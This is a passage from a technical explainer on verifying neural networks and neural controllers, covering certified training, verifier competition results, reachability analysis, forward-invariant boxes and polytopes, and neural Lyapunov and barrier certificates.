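The argument above applies to networks that compute a particular function exactly. There is more freedom in choosing a network that only has to approximate a function, and certified training uses this freedom to tighten the bounds.

A network could compute −x as 100x − 101x. For inputs in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic would then give output bounds of ±201, although the true range is only ±1. Ordinary training does not penalise such weights, because its loss depends only on the outputs. Certified training computes output bounds over a small box around each training input and penalises the worst output those bounds allow. The calculation is differentiable, so training can use gradients to find weights that give tighter bounds.

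Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained with MTL-IBP, one such method. The table shows networks for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The radius is the largest permitted change to each pixel value. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the classification.

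| Network | Radius | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| Normal width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Training the same architecture for the larger radius instead of the smaller one lowered its standard accuracy by 26 percentage points. The table contains no conventionally trained network, so it does not show the total accuracy lost by training for certification.

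The wide network for the smaller radius classified more images correctly but had a lower certified accuracy. It is not necessarily less robust, because the verifier, α,β-CROWN, failed to settle 14.3% of the cases even with 1,000 seconds per image. If the network is robust on most of those images, it could be the better of the two.

Certified training can also shape controllers, where the penalty concerns a safety or stability condition instead of an image's class.

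### How well do current verifiers perform?

VNN-COMP, an annual competition since 2020, compares verifiers on common problems and on hardware of equal cost. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The regular track in 2026 had 3,373 instances from 24 benchmarks. These are the results of the four leading verifiers and of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one:

| Verifier | Solved | Share | Incorrect result or missing counterexample |
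|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |

α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. It also won in 2025, when it solved 2,575 instances from 16 benchmarks, but the benchmarks changed too much between the two years to measure progress. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, was new. Its two developers at Stony Brook University had an AI system, Claude Code, write it over two months.

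SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and then uses linear bounds with optimised slopes, but it never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. This suggests that splitting helps mainly with proofs, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and the results include it on only 17 benchmarks.

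The 94% solved share depends on the mix of benchmarks, so it doesn't measure how many of the networks people use can be verified. Almost a third of the instances come from a single benchmark on classifying sentences, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. Some other benchmarks are deliberately hard. In the one built from the certified image classifiers, 18 of the 60 instances are cases that α,β-CROWN had previously failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

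The number of parameters is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Some properties of the largest, an image classifier called VGGNet16, allow only a single pixel to change. A small network can be harder to verify if the property has to hold over a large region.

Two benchmarks verify certificates for controlled systems, and both use small networks. One, on Lyapunov functions, has a network with 275 parameters and six inputs. The other, on safety certificates, has networks with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables. Together they supply 92 of the 3,373 instances.

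The competition also shows that a verifier can be sound in theory and still give wrong answers because of a bug. The organisers therefore include benchmarks whose answers they know in advance. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that, because of rounding, violated a property on one machine but not on another, so in 2026 the organisers reran every counterexample in a fixed software environment.

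### One pass over one set of inputs

A proved output bound means that, for every input in a given set, one pass through the network gives an output within the stated limits. It does not cover inputs outside the set or what happens after the output acts on a physical system.

ACAS Xu, one of the oldest benchmarks in VNN-COMP, has 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid another one. A verifier can prove that a network never gives a certain piece of advice when the other aircraft is in a certain region. This doesn't prove that the aircraft will avoid each other, because that depends on a whole sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move in the meantime. Sasaki et al. (2026) make the same distinction between VNN-COMP, which tests properties of networks by themselves, and ARCH-COMP, a separate competition with a category for systems controlled by neural networks.

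## How do bounds on one pass become a guarantee for all time?

One way to extend a one-pass bound to the closed loop is to repeat it. A program starts with an initial set of states, bounds where the closed loop can take them in one step, and uses the result as the starting set for the next step. Each computed set contains the reachable set, which is all the states the system can be in at that time. If no computed set contains an unsafe state, every trajectory from the initial set stays safe for the steps computed.

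### How errors accumulate

With the controller u = −x and steps of 0.1 seconds, each step multiplies the cart's position by 0.9, so a cart that starts between −1 and 1 is within about 0.005 of the centre after 50 steps.

Suppose the program uses intervals to bound the controller and the cart's motion separately. The first step gives [−1.1, 1.1], as before. Every later step multiplies the limits by 1.1, so after 50 steps they are at ±117. The bad controller u = x would actually produce these sets. The intervals show how hard the controller can push, but not which way it pushes from each position, so the calculation can't distinguish a controller that steadies the cart from one that drives it off the track.

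Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, warn that naive bounds easily lose the controller's stabilising effect. They use CROWN to get linear bounds on the controller,

Cx + d₁ ≤ π(x) ≤ Cx + d₂,

and substitute these into the equations of the physical system before computing any intervals. For the cart, C is −1 and both constants are zero. The next position is then 0.9x, and the computed set shrinks as it should.

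If the two constants differ, some error remains, but it can stay bounded. With d₁ = −0.1 and d₂ = 0.1, each step multiplies the half-width of the set by 0.9 and adds 0.01, so the half-width settles at 0.1. Without this contraction, nothing offsets the added error.

Errors also come from the shape used to enclose the set, a problem called the wrapping effect. Suppose each step turns a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees about the origin, and we enclose the possible states in an upright square after each step. Each square is √2 times as wide as the last. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed square is 16 times as wide. Shorter steps make this worse, and the growth over a full turn approaches e^(2π), or about 535, as the angle per step shrinks. Zonotopes avoid the problem here because a turned zonotope is still a zonotope, but nonlinear motion also bends sets,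 and ordinary zonotopes can't represent bent sets exactly.

### ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP, the competition that tests whole closed loops, held its eighth round for neural controllers in 2026. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. The organisers do not rank the tools.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, whose sides can curve. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach describe the physical system's motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials plus an interval that covers the remaining error. The fourth tool, immrax, uses intervals and polytopes. It only supports controllers that respond continuously, so if a benchmark's controller updates at fixed time steps, immrax checks a modified version of that benchmark.

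CORA first simulates random runs. If one of them violates the specification, it confirms the violation with a set-based calculation, because simulations are not sound. Otherwise it tries to prove the property. It proved 14 of its 23 instances, found violations in 7 and left 2 undecided. These are some of its results:

| Task | State variables | Horizon | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | Proved | 3.2 s |
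| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | Proved | 9.0 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | Proved | 33.4 s |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s | Violated | 6.8 s |
| Cart with a pole | 4 | 10 s | Proved for a smaller starting set | 227.2 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | Undecided | 95.0 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | Proved | 411.6 s |
| Navigation, set-based training | 4 | 6 s | Proved | 2.3 s |

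The docking result is a case of accumulated error. The simulated runs look stable, but Sasaki and colleagues write that the reachable set "explodes over time". The docking task has a much longer horizon than the quadrotor task and a wide range of starting positions. The number of state variables doesn't explain the difficulty, since the quadrotor has three times as many.

A "proved" result also applies only to the starting set used in the proof. For the cart with a pole, CORA reduced the starting set to 40% of its original width in each of the four dimensions, so the proof covers less than 3% of the original volume.

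The two navigation controllers have the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 64 units. One was trained with standard reinforcement learning, and the other on whole sets of states instead of single points, much like certified training for image classifiers. CORA proved the second controller safe about 180 times as fast as the first, which it could prove safe only by repeatedly splitting the set of states. The training method can therefore determine whether a proof is practical, even when both controllers are safe.

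In the VerticalCAS benchmark, a network advises a pilot every second how to climb or descend to avoid a collision, and the aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder for ten steps. Unlike the ACAS Xu properties in VNN-COMP, the benchmark covers a sequence of advice. CORA checked four initial climb rates. When the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations, CORA proved two cases safe and found violations in the other two. When the pilot always chose the acceleration that brought the aircraft closer to the intruder, only one case was safe.

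The specification requires safety for every choice the pilot could make. Choosing the most dangerous acceleration at each step does not necessarily produce the most dangerous sequence, because each choice also affects later advice. So even the one safe case does not fully prove that the specification holds.

### What happens after the horizon

Every ARCH-COMP specification has a time limit, and the longest is 40 seconds. A proof up to that limit does not guarantee safety afterward.

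The bad controller u = x, which passed a five-second simulation, would also pass a five-second proof. A reachability tool could prove that every cart starting within 0.001 of the centre stays on the track for five seconds, even though nearly all of them run off it later.

A reachability calculation can sometimes cover all time. If a later computed set lies inside the starting set, the same calculation applies again from there, and the sets computed so far contain every future state. For the cart with u = −x, the exact bound after one step is [−0.9, 0.9], which lies inside [−1, 1]. One step is enough. (If the controller updates at fixed intervals, the two sets must both be sets of states at an update.)

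This works only if the true sets shrink faster than errors enlarge the computed ones. Harapanahalli and colleagues say that the guarantees of finite-time tools do not readily extend to infinite time, and that it is unclear how to use those tools to search for invariant sets. They therefore test invariance directly, without following trajectories.

### Checking the faces of a box

The test applies Nagumo's condition to a box, in which each state variable xᵢ has a lower limit aᵢ and an upper limit bᵢ. The state can leave through the face where xᵢ = bᵢ only if xᵢ increases, so dxᵢ/dt must be at most 0 at every point of that face. On the opposite face, where xᵢ = aᵢ, dxᵢ/dt must be at least 0. A box with n variables has 2n faces, and a verifier bounds one rate of change over each. The conditions for all the faces that meet at a corner hold there, so the state can't leave through the corner either.

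For the cart, the faces of [−1, 1] are the two points x = 1 and x = −1. Even plain intervals give the exact velocity at each, −1 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1. The box therefore passes the face test, although it grew in the step-by-step calculation with the same intervals. On the face x = 1, the test fixes x at 1, so the program can't combine that position with the push for x = −1.

The other variables still range over the whole face, and separate bounds can lose the controller's effect on them. Suppose

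dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂ + u, with u = −2x₂.

The two x₂ terms cancel, so the rate is exactly −1 on the face x₁ = 1. If we bound the terms separately, with x₂ ranging from −1 to 1, the upper bound is −1 + 2 + 2 = 3, and the test fails.

Harapanahalli and colleagues use the linear bounds on the controller here too. They compute intervals J_x and J_u that contain the derivatives of the physical system's velocity with respect to the state and the control. The state then enters the bound through the combined term

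(J_x + J_u·C)·x.

In the example, the coefficient of x₂ is 2 + 1·(−2) = 0, so x₂ cancels and the bound is −1. The program adds the coefficients before multiplying by the range of x, so the controller's correction can offset the system's own motion.

### Turning the box into a moving object

Harapanahalli and colleagues use the 2n bounds to define an embedding system, which describes the motion of the box itself. Its state is the list of the box's upper and lower limits. Each upper limit moves at the verifier's upper bound on the rate of change across its face, and each lower limit moves at the verifier's lower bound. If no upper limit moves up and no lower limit moves down, the box is forward invariant. Checking this condition takes only one evaluation of the embedding system, at the box's 2n limits, and the result covers every point of the boundary and all later times.

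If the bounds on each face are exact, a box that fails the test is not invariant. With looser bounds, a box may fail and still be invariant.

The test can also include disturbances. Suppose wind adds w to the cart's velocity, where w can vary between −0.2 and 0.2, so dx/dt = −x + w. The upper limit b then moves at −b + 0.2. The box [−1, 1] passes because its upper limit moves at −0.8. If we let the limits keep moving, the box shrinks towards [−0.2, 0.2]. Every box along the way is invariant for any wind in this range, and every cart that starts between −1 and 1 approaches [−0.2, 0.2].

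Harapanahalli and colleagues prove the general version of this result. One trajectory of the embedding system gives a nested family of invariant boxes that shrink towards an attracting set of the original system. They demonstrate the method on a leader-follower system with eight state variables.

All of this assumes the network responds continuously in time. A controller that acts only at time steps needs an extra margin, like the ones for barrier conditions.

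### A system with no invariant box

Many mechanical systems have no invariant box at all. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, give the example

dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = u,

where x₁ is a position, x₂ a velocity and u an applied force.

No controller can keep the system in the box where both variables lie between −1 and 1 if it starts at the corner (1, 1). There the position is at its upper limit and still increasing at rate 1. The force changes the velocity only gradually, so it can't change dx₁/dt at that moment, and the system leaves the box. The same happens with any box around the origin, because its right-hand face always contains points with positive velocity. Barrier functions had the same difficulty with cruise control, where the acceleration appeared only after two differentiations.

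The solution is to remove the states where the system is close to a limit and moving towards it too fast. With u = −2x₁ − 3x₂, Harapanahalli and Coogan use the polytope

|x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1, |x₁ + x₂| ≤ 1.

A polytope is a region with flat faces, and this one is a hexagon, the original square with two opposite corners cut off. We can check three of its faces by hand:

- On the face x₁ = 1, the third condition requires x₂ to be at most 0. Since dx₁/dt = x₂, the position does not increase.
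- On the face x₂ = 1, x₁ lies between −1 and 0. The rate dx₂/dt is −2x₁ − 3, which lies between −3 and −1, so the velocity decreases.
- On the face x₁ + x₂ = 1, the sum changes at the rate x₂ − 2x₁ − 3x₂ = −2(x₁ + x₂) = −2, so it decreases.

Changing the signs of x₁ and x₂ gives the other three faces, so the hexagon is forward invariant.

The first face passes without any margin. At (1, 0), dx₁/dt is zero, so any disturbance added directly to it could push the state out. A disturbance in the force is less dangerous because the rates on the other two faces are at most −1 and −2, so the hexagon remains invariant under an unknown force of up to 1 in either direction.

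Another option is to change coordinates. With this controller, y₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ obeys dy₁/dt = −y₁, and y₂ = −x₁ − x₂ obeys dy₂/dt = −2y₂. Each shrinks toward zero independently of the other, so every box around the origin in these coordinates is invariant. Each such box is a parallelogram in the original coordinates. The 2023 paper on boxes already included such transformations. But a parallelogram has only two pairs of faces. If an engineer uses them to limit position and velocity separately, none are left to cut off the dangerous corners.

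### Lifting to three coordinates

A program can check the hexagon as if it were a box by giving it a coordinate for each pair of faces. Let

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂, y₃ = x₁ + x₂.

The hexagon then corresponds to the box where all three coordinates lie between −1 and 1. Only part of the box matters, because the real system always stays on the plane y₃ = y₁ + y₂.

The plain face test would fail here because y₂ could be as large as 1 under that test on the face y₁ = 1, so dy₁/dt could be positive. The program therefore first uses the equation of the plane to tighten the ranges on each face. On this face, y₂ equals y₃ − 1, which lies between −2 and 0. Since y₂ is also at least −1, its range becomes [−1, 0], and the bound on dy₁/dt is 0, as in our hand calculation. Harapanahalli and Coogan prove that if every face of the lifted box passes, the original polytope is forward invariant.

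The program must also express the velocity in the new coordinates, and it can do this in more than one way. For example, x₂ can be written as y₂ or as y₃ − y₁. These agree on the plane, but intervals treat them differently. The table compares the standard choice in the paper, which averages over the possible formulas by least squares, with the simple choice x₁ = y₁ and x₂ = y₃ − y₁. Each number is the upper bound on the rate at which the coordinate changes at its upper limit:

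| Face | True maximum | Least squares | x₁ = y₁, x₂ = y₃ − y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y₂ = 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| y₃ = 1 | −2 | −4/3 | −2 |

Both choices prove invariance, but their bounds are loose on different faces. On the last face, the least-squares bound is loose because the intervals allow y₁ and y₂ to both be zero, although their sum must be 1. In a harder problem, such looseness could make a true property fail the test. Harapanahalli and Coogan therefore let the training algorithm choose the formulas along with the network's weights, and they report that this was crucial in practice.

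### Training until the test passes

The bounds are differentiable, so an engineer can also train a network to pass the test. For each face j, let sⱼ be the guaranteed upper bound on the speed at which the state can move outwards through that face. Harapanahalli and Coogan add the penalty

Σ ReLU(sⱼ + ε)

to the ordinary training loss, where ε is a small margin. A face contributes nothing if the state moves inwards there at a speed of at least ε. Training stops as soon as every face passes.

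This penalty covers whole faces, not just training points. If the penalty is zero, the network has passed the test and its polytope is invariant, but training is not guaranteed to reduce it to zero.

The first experiment concerns a segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must balance. Its state is its tilt angle, tilt rate and forward speed. The network has two hidden layers of 32 units and learns to imitate a standard linear controller. The proof has to hold when each of 11 physical parameters is anywhere within 2% of its nominal value. To keep the bounds tight, the program splits each parameter's range in half, which gives 2,048 combinations. Each additional uncertain parameter doubles this part of the computation.

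Harapanahalli and Coogan compare their result with FI-ODE, the method of Huang and colleagues:

| Method | Time to train and certify | Certified volume |
|---|---|---|
| Polytope training | 150 s | 0.00152 |
| FI-ODE | 2,758 s | 0.158 |

Of the 150 seconds, 139 went into compiling the program, and training took 11.4. But the certified region has only about a hundredth of the volume. If the two regions had the same shape, the smaller one would be less than a quarter as wide in every direction. A moderate push could easily move the segway out of the certified region, and the proof does not cover what happens then.

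The researchers suspect the difference arises because FI-ODE adjusts its region's shape during training, while their polytope stays fixed. They also acknowledge that their test can be conservative. The faces of a larger polytope cover a wider range of states, so the bounds on them are looser and the test is harder to pass. The comparison doesn't show how long either method would take to certify a region of the other's size.

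In the second experiment, a line of vehicles shares one network. Each vehicle has a position and a velocity, and an unknown disturbance changes its acceleration by up to 10%. Every third vehicle measures its own state and its distance from the third vehicle ahead and the third behind, while the others measure only their immediate neighbours.

The polytope restricts each vehicle's position and velocity to a hexagon like the one above. In the smallest version, both must stay within 0.1 of zero, and their sum within 0.08 of zero. A vehicle at the upper position limit must therefore already be moving back at 0.02 or more, a margin our hexagon lacked at (1, 0).

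| Vehicles | State variables | Lifted coordinates | Compilation | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 36 s | 7 s |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 64 s | 58 s |
| 16 | 32 | 48 | 128 s | 170 s |
| 22 | 44 | 66 | 264 s | 408 s |
| 28 | 56 | 84 | 478 s | 1,040 s |

Training takes about 150 times as long with seven times as many state variables. That growth is between quadratic and cubic, far slower than exponential.

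However, the platoon is an easier problem than one might expect from its 56 state variables. The shared network has only six inputs no matter how many vehicles there are, and each vehicle interacts with only a few others. The training loss also contained only the invariance penalty, so the network did not have to do anything else well. A single network that takes 56 interacting variables as input would probably have looser bounds.

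### Covering a curved boundary with samples

FI-ODE certifies a curved region instead of a polytope. The region consists of the states where V(x) = xᵀPx is at most c, which form an ellipsoid in three dimensions. Training adjusts the matrix P together with the controller. The region is forward invariant if V does not increase anywhere on its surface.

The surface has no flat faces that could be checked one at a time, so Huang and colleagues cover it with small cubes:

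1. They lay a grid with spacing r over the whole space.
2. They keep the grid points where V is close enough to c. A formula based on r, the number of dimensions and the largest eigenvalue of P tells them how close. It ensures that every point on the surface lies within r/2 of a kept grid point in each coordinate.
3. They use CROWN to prove that V decreases throughout the small cube around each kept point.

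Randomly chosen points would not work, since they could leave part of the surface uncovered.

Small cubes make the bounds tight, which helps explain why FI-ODE can certify a larger region. But the number of cubes grows quickly with dimension. For a ball of radius 1 and a spacing of 0.1, the rule keeps about 90 grid points in two dimensions, 2,200 in three, 8 million in six and 100 billion in ten, whereas a ten-dimensional box has only 20 faces.

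The number of pieces may grow in the same way with the face test, because the verifier has to split a face if the bounds on the whole face are too loose. The test takes little compute when the network and the system are regular enough for one bound per face to be enough, and training with the penalty is meant to produce such a network.

FI-ODE takes longer to certify a controller when parameters are uncertain, because the program must cover their range too. For the segway with exact parameters, certification took 3.1 seconds on an ordinary processor. With each parameter uncertain by 2%, it took 3,285 seconds. The program used a finer grid of states and, judging by the listed spacings, checked 128 combinations of parameter ranges for each state. Where this failed, it refined the grid again and used 1,024 combinations. Training took 97 seconds, so with uncertain parameters most of the time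 goes into the proof.

The extra work was necessary. One controller in the study had a valid certificate for the nominal parameters and stayed in its region in all 1,000 test runs with them. When Huang and colleagues chose parameters within 2% of the nominal ones to try to make it leave the region, it stayed inside in only 69% of the runs. The certificate was correct, but it didn't cover a segway with slightly different parameters. The controller from the full training method had a certificate for the whole 2% range, and it stayed in its region in every run with either set of parameters.

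The program checks only the surface of the region, so the certificate proves that the segway stays inside, not that it settles upright. The program also limits the region to an ellipsoid, while polytope training requires someone to choose the directions of the faces in advance. The largest invariant region of a nonlinear system can have a shape that neither an ellipsoid nor such a polytope describes well.

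## Can a second neural network serve as the proof of safety?

A neural certificate is a barrier function h or Lyapunov function V that is a neural network, trained either for a given controller or together with it. A neural network can describe many more shapes than an ellipsoid or a polytope can.

Some systems need a function outside the usual families. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, give the example

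dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂.

Every trajectory of this system approaches the origin, but no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for it. The paper therefore looks for a ReLU network that is one.

A trained certificate is only a candidate, because training reduces a penalty at sampled states, while the theorems need an inequality to hold at every state of a region. It becomes a proof once a sound verifier has confirmed that the inequality holds over the whole region. The proof's validity doesn't depend on how the network was found, so poor training can waste time but can't lead to a false proof.

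### The condition in discrete time

Let the closed loop be x(t+1) = g(x(t)), with a resting point x*. The design of the network can ensure that V is zero at x* and positive everywhere else. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, use

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁,

where φ is an ordinary network, ε is a small positive number, R is a trainable matrix, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The first term is never negative, and the second is positive everywhere except at x*. Only the decrease remains to be verified.

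The set to certify consists of the states in a box B where V is below a level ρ. Its shape depends on the trained network, but α,β-CROWN only accepts boxes. Requiring V to decrease on the whole box is usually too strict, because the controller may be unable to recover from the corners. Li and colleagues therefore check that every x in B satisfies

V(x) ≥ ρ, or both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B,

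where κ is a number between 0 and 1. States at or above the level pass automatically. From any state below it, the next state is in the box and has a smaller V, so it belongs to the certified set again. The set is therefore forward invariant, and V shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − κ at every step. The requirement g(x) ∈ B is necessary because V might also be small outside the box, where the verifier has checked nothing.

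The condition can also allow for a disturbance w. V(g(x, w)) may then be as large as (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w), where ψ(w) is at most ν. The certified set remains invariant if its level ρ is at least ν/κ. With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.02, for example, ρ must be at least 0.2. The verifier treats w as an extra input, which makes the verification problem larger.

Li and colleagues use the same template to prove contraction, which means any two trajectories approach each other. The verifier then has to check pairs of states, which doubles the number of variables.

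### Why continuous time needs bounds on the gradient

The discrete-time condition compares two values of V, but the continuous-time condition depends on V's rate of change, ∇V(x)·f(x), and tight bounds on V do not bound its gradient. For example, x² + 0.01·sin(1000x) never differs from x² by more than 0.01, but its slope near x = 1 swings between −8 and 12. With the cart's controller u = −x, x² falls at a rate of about 2 there, while the function with the sine term repeatedly rises at rates of up to 8.

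For a barrier function and a fixed controller, the condition to verify is

h(x) < 0, or ∇h(x)·f(x) + αh(x) ≥ 0,

for every x in a box that contains the whole safe set. For a Lyapunov function, the rate ∇V·f must be at most −κV wherever V is at most some level c₂. Wherever this region touches the edge of the box, the velocity must also not point out of the box.

By the chain rule, the gradient of a network is a product of matrices, one for each layer. Each matrix contains the layer's weights multiplied by the slopes of its activation functions. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) bound each slope between two linear functions and multiply the matrices one at a time, starting at the output. After each multiplication, they replace the products of two varying quantities with linear bounds, as CROWN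 does for xy. They bound the physical system's velocity by a linear function plus an interval for the error, then bound its product with the gradient in the same way. Each of these steps can loosen the final bounds.

In α,β-CROWN, a user only has to add a gradient operation to the computation graph. The tutorial's continuous-time example is the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two state variables. The graph outputs V and dV/dt, and the verifier bounds both.

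A ReLU network has no gradient where a unit switches on or off. At those points, Yarbrough and colleagues use the upper Dini derivative, the rate at which V changes when the state moves slightly in its actual direction of motion. They divide the state space into the regions where the network is linear, so the gradient is constant within each region and only the physical system's velocity varies. Checking that V is positive is also easy, because a linear function on a polytope is smallest at a corner.

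The paper argues that bounding V and the dynamics together over the whole domain gives loose bounds and requires a lot of splitting. According to the paper, its program lists a network's linear regions over 150 times as fast as competing tools and proves stability for systems that current verifiers can't handle. However, a large network can have a huge number of these regions. The paper also proves that verifying such a certificate is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential running time in the worst case.

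*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses smooth networks, whose first and second derivatives give tighter bounds for branch and bound.

### Choosing the best permitted action

A control barrier function needs only one suitable action at each state. For a control-affine system, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the condition is therefore

∇h(x)·f(x) + max over u of [∇h(x)·g(x)u] + αh(x) ≥ 0.

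The expression in brackets is linear in u, so its maximum is at a corner of the permitted set. Li and colleagues' verifier compares all the corners. If each action has its own upper and lower limits, as in the work of Vertovec and colleagues, the maximizing limit is chosen for each action separately, by the sign of its coefficient.

The limits on the action can decide whether a certificate is valid. Suppose dx₁/dt = x₂ and dx₂/dt = u, and the candidate certificate is h = 1 − x₁² − x₁x₂ − x₂². At (0, 1), h is zero and dh/dt is −1 − 2u. If u can be anything from −1 to 1, the best action gives dh/dt = 1 and the state passes. If a weaker motor limits u to between −0.4 and 0.4, the best action gives dh/dt = −0.2, so the same function fails.

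A verified control barrier function proves that a safe action exists, but not that the controller chooses it. A safety filter has to select a safe action at run time, and the filter faces the problems with time steps described earlier.

### Linear bounds compared with an SMT solver

Vertovec and colleagues tested their method on six systems. Four have two state variables, with domains ranging from a 4-by-4 square to a 6-by-4 rectangle. Another is a drone that must avoid a disc of radius 0.2. It has three state variables, which are its heading and its two position coordinates in a 4-by-4 square. The largest system, a cart with a pole, has four. The cart's position may range from −2.4 to 2.4 and the pole's tilt from −30 to 30 degrees, but the cart must stay between −2 and 2 with a force of at most 10 newtons.

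The comparison is with dReal, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which checks logical formulas over real numbers. Both tools received the same trained tanh networks:

| Units in each hidden layer | Time, linear bounds | Regions examined | Time, dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.7 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.8 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 144.7 s | 9,142 | Timed out |
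| 64, 64, 8 | 5.9 s | 4,608 | N/A |
| 64, 64 | 2,146.8 s | 3,026,098 | N/A |

The linear-bound method certified the whole domain every time. In the two cases where dReal finished, the linear-bound method was more than 300 times as fast as dReal. Part of this speedup comes from the hardware, because the method ran on an ordinary graphics card, the GTX 1060, which can process many regions at once.

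The time taken depended more on the number of regions than on the size of the network. The network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units has about 66,000 parameters, roughly 15 times as many as the networks with two layers of 64, but it took less than two and a half minutes. One of the smaller networks needed three million regions and took 36 minutes.

The regions are simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents) rather than boxes. Vertovec and colleagues chose them because the barrier condition links several state variables, which makes splits along the axes less effective. For each simplex, the program first tries to prove the condition and then uses the opposite bounds to try to disprove it. If neither works, it splits the simplex in two at the midpoint of its longest edge. The smallest simplices are where h or the left-hand side of the condition is close to zero.

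Their formula checks the condition at safe states and requires h to be negative at unsafe ones, but it does not check the outer edge of the domain. One of the two-variable systems has dx₂/dt = −x₂² + u₂, with u₂ between −0.5 and 0.5 and x₂ between −2 and 2. From x₂ = −1, x₂ falls whatever the action and eventually drops below −2. A certified set containing such a state would not be invariant, even if the formula held throughout the domain. Li and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a box that contains the entire safe set.

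### Training against counterexamples

The standard way to train a certificate is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, use a version with four steps:

1. They train the controller network to imitate a standard linear controller. Starting from a random controller often fails because the closed loop may be unstable.
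2. They train V for this controller.
3. They train both networks together with the loss ReLU(V(g(x)) − V(x) + δ), where δ is the desired margin. Every ten epochs, a gradient search looks for states where V fails to decrease and adds them to the training data.
4. A verifier checks the whole region. If it finds a violation, they add that state to the data and return to step 3.

The design of V affects which regions they can certify. One of their networks satisfies μ²‖x‖²/2 ≤ V(x) ≤ ν²‖x‖²/2, with μ and ν set in advance. This makes V positive by construction and keeps the boundary V = c between two circles whose radii have ratio ν/μ. A ratio close to 1 forces an almost circular region, while a larger ratio lets the network fit a long, thin one.

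Counterexamples are single points, however, and a verifier computes bounds over boxes. Shi and colleagues point out that training can remove every counterexample it finds and still leave a network with loose bounds. Verification then needs a lot of splitting.

### Training on the verifier's own bounds

Shi and colleagues apply certified training to the Lyapunov condition. Their method, CT-BaB, divides the region of interest into boxes and minimises a guaranteed upper bound on the violation over each box. A single bound over the entire region would be far too loose, so CT-BaB also runs branch and bound during training. After each epoch, it halves every box it has not yet verified, in the direction that gives the lowest loss. For the six-variable quadrotor, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to 29 million.

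The loss needs another term to keep the certified region large. Without it, training could satisfy the condition by making V exceed ρ almost everywhere, which would leave a region too small to be useful.

After training, α,β-CROWN performs the actual proof, starting from the boxes that training produced. The table compares the results with those of Yang and colleagues, who used counterexamples. The share is the certified volume from CT-BaB divided by the volume of the box of interest:

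| System | Variables | Volume, CEGIS | Volume, CT-BaB | Share of box | Verification, CEGIS | Verification, CT-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 239 | 505 | 88% | 33 s | 1.8 s |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 58% | 39 s | 3.0 s |
| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 6.26 | 12.2 | 52% | 94 s | 5.3 s |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1.0% | 1.1 h | 49 s |
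| Quadrotor, lidar only | 8 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% | 8.9 h | 0.8 h |

The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane. In the last row, the controller receives an estimate of the state instead of the state itself. Another network computes this estimate from four lidar readings, and the estimation errors make up four of the eight variables.

The certified region in the last row has 164 times the volume of the earlier one. In eight dimensions, that makes it about 1.9 times as wide in each direction. It still covers only a thousandth of an already small box.

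Shorter verification doesn't always save time overall, because certified training is slower. For the six-variable quadrotor, training and verification together took 1.5 hours with CT-BaB and 1.2 hours with counterexamples. For the lidar version, they took 2.8 hours with CT-BaB and 9 hours with counterexamples.

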